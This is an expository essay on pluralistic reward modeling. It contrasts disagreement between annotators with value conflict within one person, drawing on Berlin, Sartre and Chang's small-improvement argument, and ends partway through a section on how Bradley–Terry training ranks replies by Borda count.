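# Conflicting values within one person and differing preferences between people in pluralistic reward modeling

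## Plural values in one person and different preferences across people

A reward model is trained on human judgments to give a numerical score to an AI system's output, and developers then train the system to score highly. Most reward models give each output a single score that is meant to hold for everybody. Pluralistic reward modeling is a family of methods that don't assume everyone wants the same thing. These methods try to preserve the variety in the judgments, usually by letting an output's score differ between people or groups.

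"Pluralism" has an older meaning in moral philosophy, most associated with Isaiah Berlin. Value pluralists hold that there are several ultimate values, that these can clash, and that no common measure settles the clash. This could be true even if only one person existed. A daughter deciding how bluntly to speak to her frightened father may want to be both honest and kind, and find no way to rank the two. It is far from obvious that a method designed for disagreement between people can represent her difficulty.

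### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models are trained on comparisons. Annotators, the people whose comparisons or ratings serve as training data, see a prompt and two replies from a language model and pick the one they prefer. Lambert (2026) describes the usual next steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF). A developer adds a small output layer to a language model so that it reads a prompt and reply and produces a single number. Training adjusts the model until the replies annotators chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. Further training then pushes the original language model toward replies that score well.

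To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so the loss is large when the model is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right.

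The formula yields probabilities because people are inconsistent, and the usual explanation is that they make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of this idea, known as Boltzmann rationality. In this model, a person has a definite utility for each option and usually picks the one with the higher utility, but sometimes chooses wrongly, more often when the utilities are close. On this view, if 62% of labels favour one reply, that reply is somewhat better and the other 38% of labels are noise.

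That story takes completeness for granted. Completeness is the assumption that of any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Scores leave room for nothing else, since of two real numbers one is larger or they are equal. (Scores also rule out cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, lists such cycles among the ways in which human data violate the Bradley–Terry model.)

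The assumption enters even earlier, in the annotation interface. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, but notes that some early work on language models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint. Developers then reduced even those graded answers to a binary label. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the whole procedure is flawed from the start because annotators cannot answer that two options are incomparable. That conclusion seems hasty, since forcing annotators to pick one option loses nothing when they have a preference. The damage depends on how often they lack one and on whether the data would reveal those cases.

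### Two crowds, one set of labels

The labels can disagree because people differ in what they prefer (interpersonal heterogeneity) or because one person holds values that clash (intrapersonal value conflict). Intrapersonal conflict is hardest to handle when the values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, explain why it matters whether a developer faces differing preferences between people or conflicting priorities within one person. The first mainly requires a fair rule for trading one person's wishes against another's, while the second mainly requires learning how the person wants to reconcile their own priorities. A voting rule may be a sensible way to settle differences between people, but it would be odd to impose one on someone who is still making up their mind.

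Conflict between one person's values is easily confused with disagreement between people, as a small example shows. A man worried about his sister's test results writes to a chatbot, which has two candidate replies. Reply A is frank about the risks but a little cold, and reply B is gentle but rather vague. Suppose everyone agrees on how candid and how kind each reply is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Written as (candour, kindness), A scores (9, 3) and B scores (4, 8). A third reply, A+, is A with one evasive phrase removed, and scores (9.5, 3).

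To choose, a person must weigh candour against kindness. Let w be the weight on candour and 1 − w the weight on kindness. The total is then 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w for A, 8 − 4w for B, and 3 + 6.5w for A+.

| Weight on candour | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

A beats B when w is above 0.5. A+ needs slightly less help and beats B when w is above roughly 0.476.

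Suppose there are two crowds of annotators. In the divided crowd, each person has one fixed weight, and the weights are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone at 0.45 prefers B and someone at 0.55 prefers A, and both are certain. In the conflicted crowd, nobody has a fixed weight. Each person regards every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as permissible, meaning that a reasonable person could trade the values off that way. Some of those weights favour A and others favour B, so the person's values don't determine which to choose. When required to answer, the person draws a weight at random from the range and answers accordingly, then draws again for the next question.

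The conflicted annotators are torn rather than indifferent. Flanigan and Si separate the two states with a variant of the runaway-trolley problem. Someone who must decide whether the trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich has no strong reason either way, while someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers has powerful reasons on both sides. The reply A+ can be used to tell the states apart. If a person valued A and B exactly equally, a slight improvement to A should put it ahead. A+ is more candid than A and just as kind, yet B still ranks higher under the permissible weights below 0.476, and the person is still torn. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and they disagree about what relation holds between options that fail to rank in this way.

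A developer who collects one anonymous label per annotator cannot tell the two crowds apart. A beats B 50% of the time in both, because half the people in the divided crowd have weights above 0.5 and half the draws in the conflicted crowd are above 0.5. A+ beats B at weights from 0.476 to 0.6, which is about 62% of the range. That share is the same whether the range describes variation across a population or within one person.

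The Bradley–Terry model offers a third explanation of the same data, in which everyone shares one score and makes errors. Fitted to these two comparisons, it gives A and B equal scores, puts A+ about 0.49 points above both, and predicts that A+ beats A 62% of the time. But A+ beats A every time in both crowds, because it is better on one value and no worse on the other. Comparing A+ with A can therefore show a developer that "one score plus noise" is wrong, but not which crowd produced the labels. Flanigan and Si prove a more general version of the point about noise. They show that Bradley–Terry and related models are a special case of their model of a person with several priorities. In this case, all the evidence for and against an option is reduced to one score difference, and indecision appears only as random variation in the answers.

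*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types in a mixed population of annotators, and that identification requires rankings of three or more replies. Such rankings would reveal a good deal about the spread of weights in the divided crowd, but they may not distinguish it from the conflicted crowd. If each conflicted annotator draws one weight and ranks all three replies by it, the two crowds produce the same rankings in the same proportions: A+ > A > B half the time, A+ > B > A about 12% of the time, and B > A+ > A about 38% of the time. A developer can tell the crowds apart by recording who gave each answer and asking the same people again, because the person at 0.45 picks B over A every time, while a conflicted person switches between them.

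Drawing a weight is only one model of how a conflicted person picks. Another person might favour candour whenever in doubt, or take whichever reply comes first on the screen. Suppose the conflicted annotators flip a fair coin whenever their permissible weights disagree. A+ then beats B 50% of the time instead of 62%, and the labels no longer match the divided crowd described above but a different one, in which half the people have a weight of 0.45 and half have 0.55. A developer who expects differences between people will therefore find some distribution of people that fits. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) similarly observes that, in real data, behaviour rarely distinguishes incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

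The distinction matters in practice for personalisation. Personalisation works for the divided crowd, because a system that learns someone's weight is 0.45 can send them B and leave them satisfied. People in the conflicted crowd have no such weight to learn, so any weight a system reports for them is made up.

### How plurality came to mean differences between people

The phrase "pluralistic alignment" comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Alignment here means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values. Sorensen and colleagues begin by observing that, even for a single prompt, "individual people vary widely in their goals, intentions, and values", and infer that systems must cater to a broader set of needs. They object that RLHF fits a model to the average preference and so treats human variation as noise,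 when they would treat it as signal.

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population gives it. The Overton version comes closest to representing a conflict within one person, because one person can find both answer A and answer B reasonable. The distributional version cannot represent such a conflict, because a model that answers A half the time and B half the time matches a population split evenly between A and B and a population in which each person is torn between them equally well.

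The roadmap's own experiments were about populations. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far language models' answers to survey questions were from the distribution of human answers, before and after alignment training (0 would be a perfect match). For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance from Japanese respondents grew from 0.33 to 0.51, and from American respondents from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance also grew for most of the other models they tested. These results were useful early evidence that alignment training could narrow the range of opinion a model expresses, but they don't show whether any individual respondent had conflicting values.

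Sorensen and colleagues propose a "jury" of annotators in which each juror is a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. A further formula combines the jurors' numbers into a measure of welfare. Each juror therefore still has a complete ranking. The paper cites Berlin and concedes, in a paragraph on limitations, that its benchmarks for weighing objectives against each other, along with most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view that values are incommensurable. It does not change its definitions in response.

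Later papers have largely kept the emphasis on differences between people. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) motivates pluralistic alignment by the fact that preferences may vary across annotators. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) also cites Berlin, but introduces pluralism as a concern with what happens when reasonable people disagree. This is not mistaken as political philosophy, but it omits Berlin's claim about the structure of values themselves, that no single ordering of them exists and some conflicts cannot be resolved without sacrificing something important. *The Specification Trap* (2025) insists on this claim and concludes that alignment researchers have not reckoned with it.

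Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that a reward function may fail to capture even one person's values because it assumes complete preferences. They concluded that reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation that grew out of the roadmap, Sorensen (2025) writes that values differ "between and within individuals" and that an individual's values are neither fully specified nor static. Sorensen defines value pluralism as philosophers do, as the view that there are many values that cannot be reduced to a single one.

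The dissertation's next chapter nevertheless begins with the roadmap's sentence about how widely people vary, and most of the research that follows concerns differences between people: describing each rater's values in a short text, grouping raters who judge alike, and predicting what a given individual will say. One project, a model called Value Kaleidoscope, comes closer to addressing conflict within a person. Given a situation, it lists the values, rights and duties that bear on it and marks whether each supports or opposes the action in question. For the worried brother, it might well list honesty and compassion on opposite sides. Sorensen uses such contrasts mainly to explain why people decide differently, but they could describe one person's indecision equally well.

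In an October 2024 talk, Kasirzadeh (2024), *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, observed that papers on pluralistic alignment tend to ask how to include the perspectives of many different people, and that many of them are not based on any theory of value pluralism. A workshop paper, Kasirzadeh (2024), *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns of "pluralistic value-washing", a superficial appeal to pluralism that hides an approach ultimately based on a single value. It recommends that developers state both their first-order choices, such as which values they mean and how they measure them, and their second-order choices about who has the legitimate authority to make the first-order ones and by what process. Kasirzadeh denies that any single implementation of pluralism is the correct one.

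This objection differs from the one the two crowds raise. A team could document every choice on both levels, consult a representative public, and still model each person in it as having one fixed weight. Kasirzadeh's talk also provides little evidence of how common value-washing is, since it relies on an impression from reading the literature and includes no count.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed how papers on AI alignment treat values. They started from four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citations, and kept 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two of the researchers then read each paper against a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in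 82%, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. 9% treat principles as the basis of values, and 91% do not specify whose values they refer to.

These figures fit Kasirzadeh's suspicion, though the sample is skewed toward it. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback or preferences, so a high share of preference-based work among the papers that cite them is unsurprising. The sample also ends in 2024, too early to include most of the work the roadmap inspired. Smart and colleagues argue, but do not show with counts, that recent pluralistic work remains tied to the same economic framework. Agreement between readers was also uneven. The text reports about 85% overall, but the fifteen figures for individual questions average about 70%. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which is decent support for the headline result.

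Smart and colleagues agreed with one another only 54% of the time on whether a paper assumes one basic value or several. Their definition of pluralism may be part of the reason. They first describe it as the view that several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves, and then add that it recognises how values vary across societies. A paper can accept either claim and reject the other. Smart and colleagues also class the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values as ultimately monistic because it resolves conflicts through a hierarchy of importance, while Kasirzadeh recommends the same theory to developers who want a firmer basis for pluralism.

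## Sartre's student and choices that values do not settle

During the German occupation of France, a young man asked his teacher, the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, for advice. The Germans had killed his elder brother in the offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. His father had quarrelled with his mother and leaned towards collaborating with the occupiers. The student lived with his mother and was her only consolation. He could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or he could stay with her and help her to live.

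Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, considers where the student might look for an answer. A Christian should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but it is unclear whether the neighbour is the mother or the patriot, and which road is harder. A follower of Kant should never treat people merely as means, but the student risks treating those who fight on his behalf that way if he stays, and his mother that way if he goes. The student himself proposed to trust his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre replies that only staying could show that he loved her that much, so he cannot also use the love to justify staying. Asking for advice does not settle the choice either, because someone who picks a priest from the Resistance, or a collaborationist one, already knows roughly what he will hear. Sartre's own advice was "You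 are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

The student's parents quarrel, but his own dilemma is between two things that he himself values. His case therefore separates plural values from differences between societies, which Smart and colleagues' definition of pluralism does not distinguish. The case is imperfect, though, because part of his difficulty is uncertainty about consequences. Whatever he did for his mother would certainly help her, but if he left for England, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre's arguments also show only that some general doctrines are too imprecise to settle the choice, so a more precise principle might still do so.

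Even if the student knew he would reach England and fight usefully, the choice would still look hard. Andersson and Herlitz use him as their first example of a hard comparison in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), and think that no amount of study or expert advice would establish whether duties to one's country matter more than duties to one's parents. Sartre explains the difficulty by claiming that no values exist before people choose, because there is no God to lay them down. One can accept that the choice is hard without accepting that explanation, and Isaiah Berlin offers a very different one.

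### Berlin's pluralism

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin says that in ordinary experience people must choose between equally ultimate ends, and that realising some means sacrificing others. He opposes monists, who believe that all genuine values must in the end fit together. He adds that human goals are not all commensurable, and that grading them all on one scale would treat moral decision as something a slide rule could do.

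The claim that some good things exclude others is separate from the claim that they lack a common measure. Someone with ten pounds may be unable to buy both a book and a meal and still know exactly what each is worth to them. The first claim is hard to deny, but the second is much more contentious, and Berlin's support for it is rather thin. He mostly appeals to experience and to the idea that a single scale would falsify our knowledge that we are free. The appeal to freedom is unpersuasive, because a person who sees clearly that one option is better can choose it freely.

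It also matters how strong a claim of incommensurability a pluralist makes. Andersson and Herlitz report four readings of the term that the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished. The mildest is that no single currency measures all values, and the most extreme is that no conflict between values has a rational solution. Berlin's phrase "not all of them commensurable" does not require the most extreme reading. It is compatible with a judge being sure that justice should override mercy in one case and having no idea what to do in the next.

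Berlin rejected the label of relativist, which critics have often given him, in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), part of his last essay. A relativist treats the choice between kindness and concentration camps as a matter of taste that nobody can argue about, like taking coffee with or without milk. For Berlin, values are objective in that pursuing them is part of being human, and their number is finite ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"). Anyone with enough imagination can therefore understand why another person pursues a value that they do not, even if they find that person's way of life detestable and feel bound to fight it.

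Pluralism is also different from disagreement between people. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin begins with a disagreement much like the choice between the frank reply A and the gentle reply B, in which one person believes in always telling the truth and another thinks the truth can be too painful and destructive. He adds that values clash just as easily "within the breast of a single individual", for whom justice and mercy may both be ultimate, and that such a clash does not imply that one of them is false. People can disagree without holding plural values, as when two people who care only about reducing suffering disagree about which policy reduces it most. A family can also face a conflict of values without disagreeing, if they all think that honesty and kindness both matter and that neither takes priority, and are equally unsure what to tell their grandmother.

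### The small-improvement argument

Berlin gives examples of conflict but no test for whether two options are unranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Decision theorists had begun to devise one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and an early version in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz, who like many others calls unranked options "incommensurable", brought the test to wide notice among moral philosophers in 1986. Ruth Chang gave it its usual name, the small-improvement argument, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002).

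Chang insists that nothing is better than anything else full stop. It is better in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Reply A is better than B with respect to candour and worse with respect to kindness, and the difficulty arises only when the covering consideration is how good each is as a reply to this worried brother. A covering consideration may be no more than a list of everything relevant, so naming one doesn't smuggle in a common scale. It does have to stay the same from the first line of the argument to the last:

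1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So A and B are unranked (from 1 and 5).

Premise 4 is part of what "equally good" means. Premise 2 is nearly as certain here, because A+ is more candid than A and just as kind. Chang warns that more of a good thing can upset a balance and make the whole worse, so the example has to assume that cutting one evasive phrase doesn't do this.

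The argument depends on premises 1 and 3. Suppose someone regards every weight on candour from 0.4 to 0.6 as permissible, and counts one reply as better than another when it scores higher at all those weights. A scores higher than B at some of these weights and lower at others, which gives premise 1. A+ still scores lower than B at a weight of 0.4, which gives premise 3. Raising A's kindness from 3 to 5 would put it ahead of B at every permissible weight. Extra candour alone could not do this, because at a weight of 0.4 even a perfectly candid version of A, scoring (10, 3), loses to B by 5.8 to 6.4.

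For Sartre's student, a small improvement might be one week less in the Spanish camp. If going to England and staying were exactly equal in value, that improvement should be enough to make him go, but it is hard to believe that it would be.

The arithmetic illustrates premises 1 and 3 but can't establish them, because it assumes a range of permissible weights, and therefore that no single weight is correct. A critic who thinks the correct weight is 0.53 will reply that A is better than B, whatever the person choosing may feel.

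### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity

Philosophers who accept that such choices are hard explain them in four main ways, which differ over whether "A is better than B" is true.

| Explanation | "A is better than B" | How A and B are related |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | True or false, but the person can't tell which | One is better, or they are equal |
| Vagueness | Neither true nor false | It is indeterminate which usual relation holds |
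| Incomparability | False | No positive comparison holds |
| Parity | False | A fourth positive comparison holds |

The simplest explanation is that we do not know how the options rank. Very different things are hard to compare, so when we fail to rank them, perhaps we should conclude only that we are unsure, not that premise 1 is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers go further and argue that ignorance is the only possible explanation, because the logic of comparative words requires that one of any two things be at least as good as the other, just as one must be at least as tall as the other.

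Chang answers with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to know. You try a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It would be odd to insist that one of the drinks really does taste better to you and that you can never find out which. (Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that by the time you reach the second drink you may have half forgotten the first. Chang suggests comparing two dresses hanging side by side instead.)

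Someone could accept this about drinks and dresses but reject it for careers and wartime duties, where nobody has the same authority over the answer. Chang therefore adds an argument that does not depend on any particular verdict. It compares a legal career with a philosophical one and varies only the lawyer's salary. With enough extra money the legal career is better, and with enough taken away it is worse. The argument assumes that one dollar can never turn the worse of two such different careers into the better. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would turn the worse career into the better, which contradicts the assumption.

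Those who attribute the difficulty of such choices to ignorance have to deny the claim about the dollar. For the two replies, if 0.5 is the one correct weight, a version of A with a candour of 8.99 is worse than B and a version with 9.01 is better. A boundary that fine is strange but not contradictory. It is harder to explain what could make 0.5 correct and 0.51 incorrect if no further facts about the replies or the brother would show which was right.

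Vagueness would explain why nobody can find the boundary. The word "bald" has borderline cases, and someone can count every hair on a borderline head and still not know whether to call it bald. If "better" is vague in the same way, each permissible weight is one way of making "a better reply" precise. "A is better than B" is true under some weights and false under others, so it is neither true nor false overall. Premise 1 then fails, because it is not definitely true that A is neither better nor worse than B. This view is attractive because everyone already believes in vagueness, so it adds nothing mysterious.

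John Broome makes a bolder argument, that vague comparisons leave no room for unranked options. Imagine a series of versions of A that are equally candid but increasingly kind. B is better than the first versions and worse than the last, and those in between are supposedly definitely unranked against B. If "better" is vague, the end of this unranked stretch should be blurred, with some version for which it is false that B is better and indeterminate whether A is. But under Broome's "collapsing principle", if one option has some claim to be better and the other has none, the first is better. A would then be better in the supposedly indeterminate cases, and the stretch would end sharply. Since comparisons obviously do have blurred edges, Broome concludes that there is no definitely unranked stretch.

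The principle is open to question, because a borderline claim to be better is not obviously enough to make something better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples, along with attempts to defend the principle or a revised version of it, and recommends caution about Broome's conclusion.

Chang has a different objection to the vagueness view, which is that hard comparisons, unlike borderline cases of a vague word, cannot be settled arbitrarily. If Jack must put Herbert, who is borderline bald, into a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald", he can toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack have nothing to argue about. But if they give different answers about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they have a real disagreement. Even with a complete list of the admissible weightings, they could still ask which one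 they ought to adopt. Chang calls this further question a "resolutional remainder". Sartre's student faces one too, because tossing a coin to decide how to use the word "better" would not address what was troubling him.

This is a good objection, but the contrast may be less sharp than Chang needs. She admits that even "bald" becomes something to argue about if, say, the tax code depends on it, so she asks us to imagine sorting cases when the result has no consequences. The student's choice is hard to imagine that way. Some of the difference between his case and Herbert's may come from the stakes rather than the kind of indeterminacy involved.

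Raz accepts the small-improvement argument and concludes that the options are incomparable. In Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would not seem better than the musical one. Raz holds that there is nothing more to say about how they compare. If two things can compare only by being better, worse or equally good, as is widely assumed, then unranked options are incomparable.

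Raz answers the common worry that nobody could justify a choice between incomparable options. He says that there are good reasons for each career, and that it is enough to choose one that is no worse than the other. On that rule, the student may reasonably go or stay. But the rule needs a supplement. Someone who has reply A+ may swap it for B, which is no worse, and then swap B for A, which is no worse than B, but A is plainly worse than A+. The same problem arises for anyone who allows a free choice between unranked options, whether or not they call the options incomparable.

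As an alternative, Chang argues that there may be a fourth way for things to compare besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. "Better than" is a positive relation because it describes how two things compare, whereas "not worse than" is negative because it only rules out one way they could compare. Two things are incomparable if only negative relations hold between them. They are on a par if some positive relation holds between them even though neither is better and they are not equal.

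Chang uses the chaining argument to show that this can happen. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are unranked for creativity. Imagine a chain of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each very slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ends with Talentlessi, a dreadful sculptor. Talentlessi is comparable with Mozart, because he is clearly less creative. Neighboring sculptors in the chain differ so little that it seems hard to believe one could be comparable with Mozart and the other not. So Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo. Since Michelangelo is neither more creative than Mozart, nor less creative, nor equally creative, some fourth relation holds between them.

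The chaining argument may just be a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into a non-heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Chang replies that "comparable", unlike "bald", does not seem to come in degrees, but does not claim that this settles the matter. Elson argues in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that this defence fails and that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with".

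Chang also accepts that the principle about tiny changes has exceptions. Some economists refuse to compare one person's welfare with another's, and call one outcome better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. By that rule, an outcome that gives two people welfare levels of 10 and 9 is incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. But if the first person's level in the second outcome rises from 9 to 10, that small change is enough to make the second outcome better. Chang therefore applies the principle only when people balance one consideration against another, and not when a rule of this kind determines the result.

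The two replies fall awkwardly between these categories. The brother does balance candour against kindness, but "ahead at every permissible weight" is also a rule. Consider a version of A so evasive that its candour is only 3, and restore the candour little by little. B is ahead at every permissible weight until the candour reaches about 7.33. At that point A draws level at the weight of 0.6, and from there up to A's actual 9 the replies are unranked. Chang could say that such a small step cannot destroy comparability, so A and B are on a par. A defender of incomparability could answer that comparability ends at 7.33 because the permissible weights stop agreeing there. The numbers fit both accounts, and which one to adopt depends on what we think a comparison is. (Hájek and Rabinowicz's work on permissible orderings belongs to an approach on which two options are on a par if it is permissible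 to prefer either.)

For the student, it matters more whether the explanation is ignorance. If one option is better and he doesn't know which, he has a reason to keep investigating, but if the options are unranked, he would still have to choose however long he investigated. Chang's case against ignorance is fairly strong for matters of personal taste but weaker for moral choices like his. The small-improvement argument alone does little to decide between incomparability and parity, since both are consistent with its conclusion.

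### Monism and everyday trade-offs

A monist may suspect that pluralists stop their analysis too early. Perhaps candour and kindness both matter because they help people's lives go well. A utilitarian would ask which reply will leave the brother better off in the long run, and the same kind of question about the student's mother and occupied France. Sartre's account gives this view some support, since it dwells on how likely each choice is to achieve anything. A monist could say that once the student had estimated the probabilities and the effects on everyone's welfare, he would have an answer or at least know what he was looking for.

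This works only if grief, loyalty and political freedom all contribute to one quantity at rates the student can find out. Calling the quantity "well-being" doesn't supply the rates. If he can't weigh his loyalty to his dead brother against his mother's grief, he probably can't work out how much each contributes to well-being either.

The number of values a person holds does not determine whether they can rank all their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Chang's observation that for John Stuart Mill pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so some pleasures might be incomparable even if pleasure were the only value. Pluralism, meanwhile, is compatible with a complete ranking. A person who cares about two distinct things, with a fixed weight of 0.45 on candour, can rank any two replies.

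A more practical objection is that people trade these values off all the time. Whether the student goes or stays, he will have put one value ahead of the other. If people make such trade-offs whenever they act, there must surely be some rate at which they exchange one value for another.

But we can learn very little about a rate of exchange from a single choice. Someone who picks A over B may give A any fixed weight above 0.5, or may have no fixed weight and have picked on impulse. If, as Sartre suggests about love, the strength of the student's devotion is settled only when he stays, then his staying is not evidence of a valuation he already had. To claim that he had a rate of exchange, we would have to show that it existed before the choice and constrained what he did next.

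Pluralists can also agree that people weigh values against each other. Berlin writes that the extent of people's liberty must be weighed against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order, but he rejects the idea that this amounts to reading the answer off a scale. The objection does count against anyone who thinks that different values can never be compared. Talentlessi, a sculptor, is less creative than Mozart, a composer, and a reply that is slightly more candid than B but viciously unkind is worse than B. People can evidently balance one value against another in clear cases like these, but it doesn't follow that they will find a balance in every case.

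### Regret, commitment and refusal

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two obligations conflict, acting on one does not cancel the other. Someone can be confident that they acted for the best and still reasonably regret what they left undone, which is different from thinking they made a mistake.

James Griffin and Thomas Hurka have shown that people can feel such regret even when they clearly rank one option above the other, so the regret is not a sign that the options were unranked. For Griffin, what we lose in a choice may be irreplaceable even when the choice is easy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who much prefers vanilla may take two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate, whereas nobody who takes two scoops of vanilla over one misses the single scoop. Likewise, a person with a fixed weight of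 0.6 on candour clearly prefers A to B but still gives up five points of kindness, and the extra candour does not give the brother any of that kindness back.

This kind of regret can therefore be justified even when the values can be ranked, and perhaps even when only one value is at stake. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to decide which of her two children will live. She has the same reason to save each, and neither child could replace the other.

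Commitment differs because it has a distinctive role only when the options are unranked. In later work summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from the facts about the options, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing themselves. When two options are on a par, the given reasons no longer guide the choice. The student can then commit to one of them, which gives him a reason to stick to it. If he joins the Free French, the defeat of Germany becomes his cause in a way it was not before.

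Chang's view is close to Sartre's advice to invent. But Sartre thinks no values are in place before the choice, while Chang thinks there are values that may decide it. If staying were clearly better, the student could not make going right just by committing himself to it. If the options were exactly equal, he could toss a coin and would not need to commit. Chang reserves commitment for options on a par, but a defender of incomparability can give it a similar role. Raz also thinks that unranked options let people exercise their will.

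Commitment would also block the swaps from A+ to B and then to A, because someone who committed to gentleness when choosing B now has a reason to turn down A. Broome instead blocks them by holding that choosing B over A+ already means choosing it over anything worse than A+, including A, so taking A later means repudiating the earlier decision. He thinks people are free to do that, and that the puzzle arises only if they endorse both decisions at once. Chang's view also faces a difficulty here. If one act of will can create a reason, another can presumably cancel it, so it isn't clear how firmly a commitment binds. When a commitment does last, an observer who met the brother only afterwards would see him choose B over A every time and might assume his weight had been 0.45 all along.

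Some people refuse certain trade-offs. Raz imagines a person being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, but Raz does not think this is because companionship is worth more than money. If it were, taking the money would be against reason, and Raz denies that it is. Raz argues that part of being capable of companionship is believing that it is incommensurable with money. People who would name a price have chosen another kind of life, which may be fulfilling, but they are not capable of companionship in this sense. Chang objects that whether the two are incommensurable then seems to depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

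Elizabeth Anderson gives a different reason for refusing to compare. Suppose you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks that, morally, you would ordinarily consider what you owe your mother and what you owe your friend, and would have no use for judging which of them is worth more overall. On her pragmatic theory of value, a comparison that serves no practical purpose is neither true nor false. Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson considers pointless, and that two goods can be comparable without having some single property in common.

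Raz and Anderson both deny that the usual ranking holds between the goods in question, but a person can refuse a trade-off without sharing that view. Someone might care about both candor and kindness but refuse to give up any candor for any amount of kindness, considering kindness only when two replies are equally candid. This person prefers A+ to A and A to B, and can rank any two replies whose scores differ.

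## One reward score, or several, for a divided population

A reward model that gives each reply one score has to turn all the disagreement in its training data into a single ranking. Developers seldom choose a rule for doing this. They pool everyone's labels, drop the record of who gave which, and minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. The resulting ranking still follows a well-known voting rule, the Borda count.

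### One score for everyone

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule by studying hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their answers depend on income, which is the hidden context because it isn't recorded in the data. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the money lose a great deal.

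Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks options by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate points for every rival that each voter ranks below them. In reward modeling, an option's Borda count is the average probability that annotators choose it over another option.

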